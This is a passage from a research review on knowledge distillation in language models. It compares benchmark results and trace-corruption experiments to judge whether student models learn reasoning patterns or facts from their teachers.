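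On the two knowledge-heavy tests, students trained on explanations did much worse than those trained on plain answers. Magister and colleagues also found little benefit on StrategyQA, and suggest that small models lack the facts it requires. They report an improvement from 68.12% to 71.98% in the text, but in their table, the higher score belongs to a student trained on reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. The student trained on PaLM's explanations scored 67.15%, slightly below the baseline.

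Missing facts could explain the StrategyQA results, but so could flawed reasoning in the training data. Ho and colleagues' teacher scored 53.57% on StrategyQA, where guessing would give 50%. They kept explanations that ended in the right answer, but a false argument about a yes-or-no question does so about half the time, so their student may have trained on a lot of flawed reasoning. Magister and colleagues' students also had about a fifth fewer StrategyQA examples than the baseline because the filter had removed the rest.

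Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, found that training a model to reason better in one subject can make it much worse at other tasks. They took about 130,000 correct solutions to GSM8K problems from an OpenAI model and trained FlanT5 models on the teacher's five most likely tokens at each position. The largest student, with 11 billion parameters, improved from 16.1% to 27.1% on GSM8K and from 51.7% to 63.0% on MultiArith. But its score on BigBench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks, fell from 41.8% to zero when it had to reason step by step and from 47.4% to 19.6% when it answered directly.

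This is some evidence against the first part of the claim, that the student learns ways of proceeding that work on any subject. But a score of zero isn't a reliable measure of the student's reasoning, because many BigBench Hard tasks are multiple-choice and even a model that guessed would get some right. The student also lost its step-by-step ability on these tasks almost as soon as training began. It had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, but the large drop in its direct-answer score suggests that it lost more than the format.

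Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, instead trained T5 models on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the explanation, with a prefix to tell the model which to do. At test time the student gave only the answer. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available examples, outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had only a few examples in its prompt.

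These students wrote no steps before answering, so written reasoning can't explain their improvement. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the explanations contained useful task knowledge, such as "Area = length × width", which a small model would otherwise need many examples to learn. Such a formula is hard to classify because the student has to store it like a fact but can apply it like a procedure.

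Microsoft developed Orca (2023) in direct response to the criticism that students learn only style. Its developers agreed that earlier students had copied ChatGPT's style without its reasoning, but blamed the shallow answers those students were trained on. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on detailed explanations from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on BigBench Hard. Orca's training data covered many kinds of task, unlike Fu and colleagues' data, which probably helps explain why their results on BigBench Hard were so different. The test mostly measures reasoning, so Orca's score supports the first part of the claim but is little evidence about the second.

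### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with a far stronger set of students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1, the teacher, largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. R1 learned to write long traces in which it checks its work and tries other approaches. DeepSeek then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, and the rest covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks.

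The distilled models did better at reasoning than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on smaller models. It found that distillation worked better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

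That last comparison is good evidence that the students learned something from the traces that would have been hard to learn by trial and error. It doesn't show whether this was a new ability, which researchers have since used pass@k to check.

DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics, programming and science, but not on factual recall, so their scores aren't evidence for or against the second part of the claim. It did publish factual scores for the teacher, including one on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory.

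| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 20.1 |
| V3 | V3-Base plus conventional fine-tuning | 24.9 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 30.3 |
| R1 | V3-Base plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 30.1 |

R1-Zero gained 10 points on SimpleQA after extra training in which it attempted reasoning problems and was rewarded for accuracy and format. That training is very unlikely to have taught it the answers. It more likely made the model better at recalling what it had stored, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with reasoning switched on and off, and at answering a plain question in the expected form. On a Chinese version of the test, however, R1-Zero scored 66.4%, slightly below V3's 68.0%, so reasoning training doesn't always improve recall.

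If a student of R1 gained 10 points on SimpleQA, then, this wouldn't show that it had learned new facts from its teacher.

### Explanations with retrieved facts

If small student models learn how to reason but lack facts, giving them the facts at test time should help. In *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this on questions from the US medical licensing exam. They trained FlanT5 students on ChatGPT's explanations, with and without a relevant passage from Wikipedia.

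During training, they used the teacher's explanation as the search query to find passages. At test time the student has only the question, which often mentions symptoms without naming the relevant disease or drug. They therefore trained a second model to re-rank the search results, putting first the passages that the explanation would have found. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

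| Training and test conditions | 250M student | 780M student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 30.71 | 34.49 | 37.39 |
| Explanations | 31.03 | 39.62 | 46.32 |
| Explanations and keyword search | 33.14 | 41.87 | 47.27 |
| Explanations and re-ranked search | 38.15 | 44.59 | 48.94 |

Explanations alone added 0.3 points for the smallest student and 8.9 for the largest. Re-ranked search then added 7.1 points for the smallest and 2.6 for the largest. Kang and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise knowledge. They also give a theoretical argument based on an artificial task in which a model must complete long random strings. The model must memorise the strings in full unless it has a reference library, in which case it need only store enough to pick out the right string. That takes a few dozen bits, even if the library contains a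 million strings.

One patient in the test has lost weight, feels warm all the time and has a fast pulse. The largest student trained without retrieval correctly suspects Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, but wrongly gives glucocorticoids as the first-line treatment. When given a passage about the disease, the student makes the same diagnosis and correctly chooses methimazole. Both explanations go from symptoms to diagnosis to treatment, and the only error in the first is the false fact about treatment.

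Kang and colleagues examined 30 questions that ChatGPT answered correctly and their student with retrieval got wrong. In 15 of them, the search had failed to find a relevant passage. In the other 15, the student had the relevant information but reasoned incorrectly. The contrast between small and large students also depends on the re-ranking model, which was trained on the teacher's explanations. With plain keyword search, the gains were 2.1, 2.3 and 1.0 points. On StrategyQA, re-ranked search added only one or two points at every size.

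The experiment still shows more than a single benchmark score could, because it changes the student's access to facts while keeping its size and training explanations the same. The results suggest that missing facts hold back small students in medicine but account for only part of the gap to the teacher.

### Phi-4 and other models trained on synthetic text

Microsoft's Phi-4 has perhaps the most uneven scores across benchmarks of any well-known student model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text written or rewritten by other models, with GPT-4o as its teacher. The table compares it with other models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

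| Model | Parameters | MATH | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 80.4 | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 14 billion | 75.6 | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 72 billion | 80.0 | 49.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 billion | 66.3 | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | 74.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o, in mathematics and science but scored less than a tenth as high on SimpleQA. This would be expected if distillation transfers reasoning patterns rather than facts, but there are other explanations. The two Qwen models come from the same family, and the larger one scored almost twice as high on SimpleQA but only about 4 points higher on MATH. A small model can therefore be nearly as good as a large one at mathematics and much worse at recalling facts because of its size alone.

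Llama scored twice as high on SimpleQA as a Qwen model of about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine the score. Their developers used different pretraining text and fine-tuning, and the scores can't show which of these mattered.

Phi-4's SimpleQA score of 3.0 also understates its factual knowledge. Its developers trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the scoring method favoured the version that guessed. Before this training, the model scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Abdin and colleagues consider the final behaviour better despite the lower score.

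Microsoft's internal experiments are more informative, because they varied the training text and kept the model's size nearly constant. One experiment compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text with Phi-3-medium, an earlier 14-billion-parameter model trained on both web pages and synthetic text. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH, 12.1 points higher on a programming test and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

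The Phi-4 Technical Report also compares models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. A quarter of the training text was the same for every model, and the rest varied. When the rest was all synthetic, the model scored 4.0 points higher on MATH and 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA than one trained on Phi-4's final mixture. When web pages replaced part of the synthetic text, the MATH score fell to 0.7 points below the final mixture's, and the TriviaQA score rose to 6.9 points above it. TriviaQA was the only test on which web pages clearly helped.

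This is the clearest support in these comparisons for the idea that models get facts from web text and reasoning from a teacher's text. It also fits the third part of the claim. Abdin and colleagues point out that people often write solutions in an order that is hard for a model to learn from. A person may work out the final answer elsewhere and write it first, so a model trained on the page has to predict the answer before seeing any steps. A model generates each token from the ones before it, which should make its reasoning easier for another model to follow.

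But these experiments were about pretraining. A student in ordinary distillation has already been trained on web text, while the synthetic-only model had not. Its poor trivia score shows only that its training text didn't supply the facts. A variant of the same experiment suggests that a student can learn facts from a teacher. When Microsoft's developers replaced half of the synthetic text with web pages that a model had rewritten, the gap on TriviaQA shrank from 14.8 points to 7.7, and the advantage on MATH grew from 4.9 points to 8.1. The rewritten pages were also a model's output, but they kept facts from the originals, and the student was trained on each source more than 20 times.

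## Experiments that alter the teacher's reasoning before training

To test which part of a teacher's answer helps the student, researchers can change one property of a set of reasoning traces, such as the order of the steps, and train two copies of the same student, one on the original traces and one on the changed ones. If everything else stays the same, the difference in scores comes from the change. This test is more direct than most benchmark comparisons, which can't show which part of the answer helped. In practice, it is hard to change only one property of a text, and this difficulty causes much of the disagreement about these experiments.

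### Three readings of the gain

A student that improves after training on traces could have learned at least three things. It could have learned valid inference, which means writing steps that follow from the problem and from earlier steps. It could have learned habits, such as planning, checking a result or backtracking, without getting better at the individual steps. Or it could have learned a surface form that happens to raise its score, with long answers laid out in steps and words like "wait". Valid inference and habits both count as reasoning patterns. If the gain came only from surface form, the claim that distillation transfers reasoning patterns would be mostly wrong.

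Each reading predicts different losses when researchers damage the traces.

| Change to the traces | Valid inference | Habits | Surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers inside the steps | Large loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Words such as "wait" removed | Small loss | Small loss | Some loss |
| Steps shuffled | Large loss | Large loss | Small loss |
| Trace taken from another problem | Large loss | Some loss | Small loss |

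### Damaged steps and disordered steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested most of these changes on one student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first trained it on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics and programming problems, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. For the alterations, they used 4,618 mathematics traces with correct final answers from a different teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model.

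To change the content of the traces, the researchers replaced the correct traces with an equal number that ended in a wrong answer, changed digits at random, or removed words such as "wait" and "but" that often introduce a second thought. To change the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps, with a new step wherever the teacher backtracked, checked something or otherwise changed course. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other traces. They left the written solution that followed each trace intact.

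The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics tests. The student averaged 54.2 before training and 66.3 after training on the unaltered traces.

| Alteration | 20% or 33% altered | 50% or 67% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | – | – | 63.1 |
| Digits changed | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning words removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
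| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong final answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points compared with training on unaltered traces, and changing 70% of the digits lowered it by only 4.3. Shuffling all the steps lowered it by 10.2 points, and replacing them all lowered it by 21.8, to well below its score before training. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps matters little.

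The damaged traces are strong evidence against the view that students improve by copying the surface form of reasoning. A student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. A student trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as the original student and used 45 times as many of these words, but scored slightly lower than the original. A student that never saw these words in training kept most of the gain from training on intact traces.

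The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average, so each problem moves the average by 0.8 points. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point drop from wrong answers. Removing 20% of the reasoning words lowered the average by 4.0 points, while removing half of them lowered it by only 0.4, which is hard to explain except by chance. Drops of 10 points or more are too large to explain by chance. But shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of the steps, the smallest share tested, lowered the average by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as the changes to content did.

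Li and colleagues also suggest that the student needed little new knowledge. They repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the student's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller number of added ones. The results were about as good as with full training, although earlier work had found LoRA weak on tasks that require new knowledge. This evidence is only indirect. The student has 32 billion parameters, and they trained fewer than 5% as many, but 5% is still 1.6 billion. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, that many could store more facts than a few thousand mathematics answers are likely to contain.

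The experiment that changed digits is more informative about the role of facts. With half of the digits changed, the traces were full of false numerical statements, yet the student still got most of the benefit, so its gain is very unlikely to have come from memorising particular numbers. It could still have learned theorems and formulas written in words and letters, because the experiment didn't alter those.

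### Does content matter?

The student's collapse to 2.7 when all the digits were random shows that content matters at some point. The collapse may have been so sudden because the student tolerated corruption as long as enough correct content remained to learn from. Li and colleagues replaced each selected digit with a random one from 0 to 9, which matches the original a tenth of the time. When they selected 70% of the digits, any given digit stayed correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared with probability 0.07. The correct digit was still about five times as common as any other, so a student that learned these frequencies would rank it first. At 100%, all ten digits were equally common, so the student would learn to write random numbers. This calculation is a simplification, because the earlier digits in a trace were corrupted too, and the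 student often lacked the information to determine the correct digit.

Training on traces with wrong final answers is an even weaker test of whether content matters, because most of the content can still be correct. In the methane example, a teacher that wrote 0.5 × 44 = 24 would get the wrong answer, but the plan, the formulas, the equation and the molar masses would all be correct. A trace of several thousand tokens can contain a hundred sound steps and one mistake. The problems the teacher got wrong were probably also harder, and harder problems may make better training material.

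Shuffling also changes the content, even though it keeps every sentence, because it breaks up valid inferences by separating conclusions from their premises. For example, the sentence that multiplies 0.5 by 44 depends on an earlier one that calculates the 44. If the multiplication comes first, the student has to predict a number that nothing before it supports, so it practises stating results without justifying them. Deleting steps removes content, and replacing them also brings in content from other problems, so a step about combinatorics can end up in the middle of a geometry proof.

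The large losses therefore fit the valid-inference reading as well as the habits reading. They show that a step has to connect to what comes before it, which is necessary both for deriving a result and for checking one. The published version of the paper, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), drops "Structure, not content, is what matters!" from the title. It still calls structure critical, but the more modest title suits the results better.

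### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much wrong reasoning a student model can tolerate in its training data. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on solutions to the MATH training problems, some written by humans and others by a larger model in the same family, Gemma-2-27B-IT. They also prompted the larger model to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with its solutions that reached the correct answer.

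The table shows the student's best score on 500 MATH test problems during training and its loss at the start of training. The loss is lower for text that the student already predicts well.

| Training data | Score (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17 | 0.86 |
| Traces with correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
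| 50% completely flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

Ordinary traces with wrong answers did about as much harm as a mixture in which a quarter of the traces were completely flawed. When all the traces were flawed, the student scored 8%, compared with 12% before training. These traces were still orderly step-by-step solutions from the same teacher, so form alone did not help, and the student needed reasoning that was at least partly correct. This result is the best evidence against inferring that content does not matter from the fact that wrong answers barely hurt.

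Chandra and colleagues also read 10 traces with wrong answers and 10 with correct answers. They found only minor problems in 6 of the wrong-answer traces and fundamental flaws in 4 of the correct-answer traces. In one problem, the task was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one mathematics course. The teacher split the choices into three overlapping cases, counted three ways for each, and got the correct total of 9 by luck, so rejection sampling would keep the trace.

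On some tasks, wrong answers matter much more. In Countdown, a model has to combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. Three students scored 16–21% after training on traces that missed the target and 34–38% after training on traces that hit it. A failed Countdown trace contains plenty of correct arithmetic but never a successful search, which may be what the student most needs. On the easier GSM8K problems, traces with wrong answers did as well as or slightly better than traces with correct ones, though the comparison used only 594 examples of each.

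Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of machine-written traces to their being closer to what the student itself would write. In support of this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. The small student's score rose from 17% to 20%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter student from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training data. The explanation has limits, though, because paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the student. The completely flawed traces were also as predictable as the correct ones but gave by far the worst result, so a familiar style can't make up for bad reasoning, though it seems to make good reasoning easier to learn.

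### Imitation traces

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and identified four types of phrase that mark a change of direction: noticing an error ("Wait"), checking ("Let me check"), trying another approach ("What if") and pulling ideas together ("Now I see how"). They then told GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, to solve problems using these phrases, and kept the traces that ended in correct answers. For comparison, they collected the same number of real traces from R1, about 18,000.

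They also made two control sets. In one, GPT-4o-mini altered the imitation traces to end in wrong answers. The other had questions and answers with no traces. The table shows the scores of three students on the same 500 MATH problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| Imitation traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
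| Imitation traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitation traces produced around 90% of the gain that R1's traces did for the two smaller students, and about half for the largest. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

"Style" is a misleading name for what Lippmann and Yang varied, because their prompt told GPT-4o to restate the problem, weigh alternatives, test intermediate results and backtrack. These are reasoning habits, not just the words that go with them. With this prompt, GPT-4o's score on the MATH problems rose from 75.4% to 81.2%, so the instructions changed how well it reasoned. Lippmann and Yang note that the traces contain correct reasoning up to the answer, even in the set with wrong answers, and say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Their results fit an explanation based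 on reasoning habits better than one based on surface form.

Wrong answers also did more harm here than in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two smaller students lost 16.0 and 14.2 points, more than half of what they had gained from the imitation traces. The largest student lost only 3.2 points on the MATH problems, but its AIME score fell from 46.7% to 26.7%. Wrong answers may therefore harm small students more than they harmed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

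Before that change, the largest student, trained on GPT-4o's imitation traces, solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved only 5 with the same prompt. GPT-4o can hardly have taught it to solve problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve itself. The student must already have had much of the ability, and the traces got it to work for longer and in a more useful way. Li and colleagues' results suggest the same. On OlympiadBench, their fine-tuned students did about as well in one attempt as the original students did with the best of 2 to 16 attempts.

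Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for surface form in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, because they used so few training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10 short worked solutions for 20 passes and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
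| Solutions with steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

A model can't learn much mathematics from ten solutions, so most of the 26-point gain must come from abilities it already had. Yang and colleagues found no further benefit from using up to 2,500 examples from each source. They call the effect "format alignment" and argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches small models to imitate the format of a step-by-step solution.

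The same 10 examples barely helped DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose average on six tests rose from 9.9 to 10.2. The model could learn mathematics, since its developers' fine-tuned version scored 37.8. A format can therefore bring out ability only in a student that is ready to use it. Like LIMO's result, the large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on the model's heavily mathematical pretraining.

In this study, "format" includes working through a problem step by step, which is a reasoning pattern by most definitions. If format were all that mattered, the mismatched solutions, which kept coherent steps in order but paired them with an answer they didn't support, should have worked as well as the correct ones. Instead, training on them lowered scores by 17.3 points, more than training on shuffled steps did. The ranking varies by test, however. On college mathematics, students trained on mismatched solutions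 scored 45.1%, and those trained on shuffled steps scored 21.8%. The solutions were also short and contained no self-correction, so the study provides little evidence about habits like backtracking.

### Traces from unrelated problems

If surface form were enough, a student should benefit from a trace from a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a case where this seems to happen. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and the correct path. The traces recorded a standard search algorithm, A*, as it explored the grid cell by cell, so a program could check every step. In the "swapped" version, each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the trace from a different maze.

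A later version of the experiment used Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, and fewer examples. The table gives the share of mazes solved. All the students trained on one type of maze, and the last column shows Qwen3-8B's results on another type.

| Training data | Model trained from scratch | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, new type of maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
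| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The model trained from scratch did slightly better when trained on irrelevant traces than on correct ones, even though none of the traces it wrote were valid for the maze it was solving. The advantage was much larger with a different type of training maze (89.1% compared with 56.2%). Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces can raise accuracy without meaning anything to a human reader. The extra tokens may help by giving the model more computation before it answers, as when Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a repeated empty phrase.

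The Qwen3-8B results look quite different, though Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with this. Training on swapped traces was no better than training on paths alone, apart from a negligible difference on one type of maze that the model almost never solved. Correct traces gave the best results on four of the five types. On the fifth, full of open caves and loops, paths alone did best with 61.5%, ahead of correct traces with 53.4% and swapped traces with 38.1%. These results are more relevant to distillation, which nearly always starts from a pretrained student, though Qwen3-8B may have seen similar mazes in pretraining.

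A later test by some of the same researchers suggests that the benefit of irrelevant traces is specific to mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school-mathematics problems, again with traces that a program could check. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and the harder test problems took 20 or more.

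| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| None | 87.6 | 18.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 43.5 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 18.4 |

Here swapped traces were worse than no traces at all. The model trained on them scored as high as 81.7% only because many of the test problems were short enough to solve without any working. On problems with 20 operations, it did little better than always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time. Correct traces, by contrast, allowed a model to solve problems longer than any in its training data, which is the kind of generalisation expected under the valid-inference reading.

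But scrambling the tokens in the first tenth of the sentences did no harm, although it made every trace invalid. The model may have been able to use the rest of the trace, which was still readable, and the correct names and numbers that remained in the scrambled part. Even the model trained only on perfect traces did not always reason validly. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, but typically used the wrong quantity in a step. So a student can learn a lot of valid inference from its training data and still reach correct answers in some other way on hard problems.

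*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) also reports a loose connection between correct traces and correct answers, in distillation for question answering. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and incorrect traces did not necessarily lower accuracy. R1's long traces produced the best students, although people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

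### Checking and dead ends

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gives the most direct support for the view that distillation transfers reasoning habits. It fine-tuned small models on solutions that showed habits such as backtracking, then trained them with reinforcement learning on Countdown. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B performed equally well whether the solutions were correct or incorrect, as long as they showed the habits. Training the models to write more tokens without the habits did not help.

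This seems to conflict with Chandra and colleagues' Countdown results, where correct traces roughly doubled the score. Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because it rewarded correct answers and could therefore repair what the incorrect solutions had taught. A student that only imitates its teacher gets no such correction. The experiment shows that habits are a good starting point for further training, but not how much they help without it.

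Using a reasoning habit more often doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) looked for what distinguishes successful traces from unsuccessful ones. They had ten reasoning models answer each of several hundred mathematics and science questions 16 times, and compared only traces on the same question so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the results. For most models, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of checking were more often correct. The best predictor of success was the share of steps in branches the model abandoned. This share was lower in successful traces for all ten models.

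Models might check and backtrack more when their reasoning is already going wrong. To test whether dead ends themselves do harm, Feng and colleagues cut them out of traces that had ended in wrong answers and let the model continue from there. R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time when it continued from just after its last dead end, 23.8% when that dead end was removed, and 22.6% when a short summary replaced it. The size of this effect may not be typical, because they chose only failed traces, in which dead ends are especially likely to have been misleading. But the result shows that a mistake can still affect a model's reasoning after the model has identified it and backtracked.

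Li and colleagues' results give a reason for caution about removing dead ends from a teacher's traces before training. Their student that saw only the finished solutions, with all the thinking deleted, averaged 49.5, almost 5 points less than before training. Li and colleagues suggest that students need examples of running into errors and recovering from them. Dead ends could be useful in training, where they come with a recovery, but harmful when the student produces its own. Neither experiment measured the effect of removing only the dead ends, however, because Li and colleagues' deletions also removed useful steps, and Feng and colleagues trained no students.

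## Experiments whose training data contain no new knowledge

A trace with shuffled steps or wrong digits still contains facts, so experiments that alter traces can't rule out that the student gained from those facts. Other experiments try to keep new knowledge out of the training data. If the data contain no correct information that the student lacks, any improvement must come from something else, such as the reasoning patterns in the traces or their format.

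An improvement under these conditions shows that a student can do better without new facts, but not that students learn no facts from ordinary training data, where new ones are available. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so researchers approximate these conditions, for example by using only traces with wrong final answers or only problems the student can already solve. Data chosen in these ways still contains some new knowledge.

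### Training only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, answered 3,000 competition-style problems 16 times each. They split the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and trained separate copies of four students on each group. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests after training with the standard loss.

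| Student | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Yu and colleagues also trained the students with the simpler loss that adds up −p. Across both losses, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. They kept 94.7% of the gain over the base model, which is more informative because it excludes what the students could already do. Llama lost the most, keeping only 79% of its gain under the standard loss. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups differed by about one point on average.

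The result also held with other teachers. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher, the two Qwen3 students scored 22.2 and 38.4 after training on wrong answers, compared with 22.8 and 38.5 after training on correct ones. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, which writes much longer traces, they scored 20.4 and 44.4 after training on wrong answers, compared with 20.9 and 46.5 after training on correct ones.

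So the students did not need correct final answers. But Yu and colleagues sorted the traces only by final answer, so much of the content could still be correct, as it could in Li and colleagues' traces. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ... × 2008/2004. The teacher correctly writes each fraction in the form (n + 1)/n and cancels almost everything, but it starts n at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student that had never seen this kind of cancellation could learn it from this trace just as well as from a correct one.

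Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct in this way, and say that their conclusion applies best to local errors. Chandra and colleagues found that training on completely flawed traces left a student worse than before, which suggests that the limit is real.

Adding wrong traces to a small set of correct ones can also improve a student. Yu and colleagues found that a student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, while one trained on those traces plus five wrong ones for each averaged 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that wrong traces help as much as additional correct ones would.

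### Five hundred problems or sixteen thousand

If students were mainly learning facts, a training set that covers more problems should work better, because it would mention more theorems and formulas. Yu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of problems while keeping the total number of sampled answers at 64,000. The teacher answered 500 problems 128 times each at one extreme and 16,000 problems 4 times each at the other. They kept only the correct answers.

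| Student | 500 problems | 16,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.1 | 28.8 |

Covering 32 times as many problems made no real difference. The students may still have learned some mathematics, since competition problems share many techniques and 500 problems could cover the most useful ones. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that students improve by accumulating many separate facts. Hu, Lu and colleagues also report a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

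### Problems from the training set and problems already solved

Yu and colleagues also tested the students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have scored close to zero. However, the teacher's wrong answers to the same problem often differ, which would make them harder to memorise.

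This student solved only 36.4% of the problems, compared with its teacher's 46%, even though it had gone through correct solutions to many of them three times in training. Some of the problems had no correct trace to learn from, but the student clearly hadn't memorised the answers to the rest. This supports the second part of the claim, at least for the answers to particular problems.

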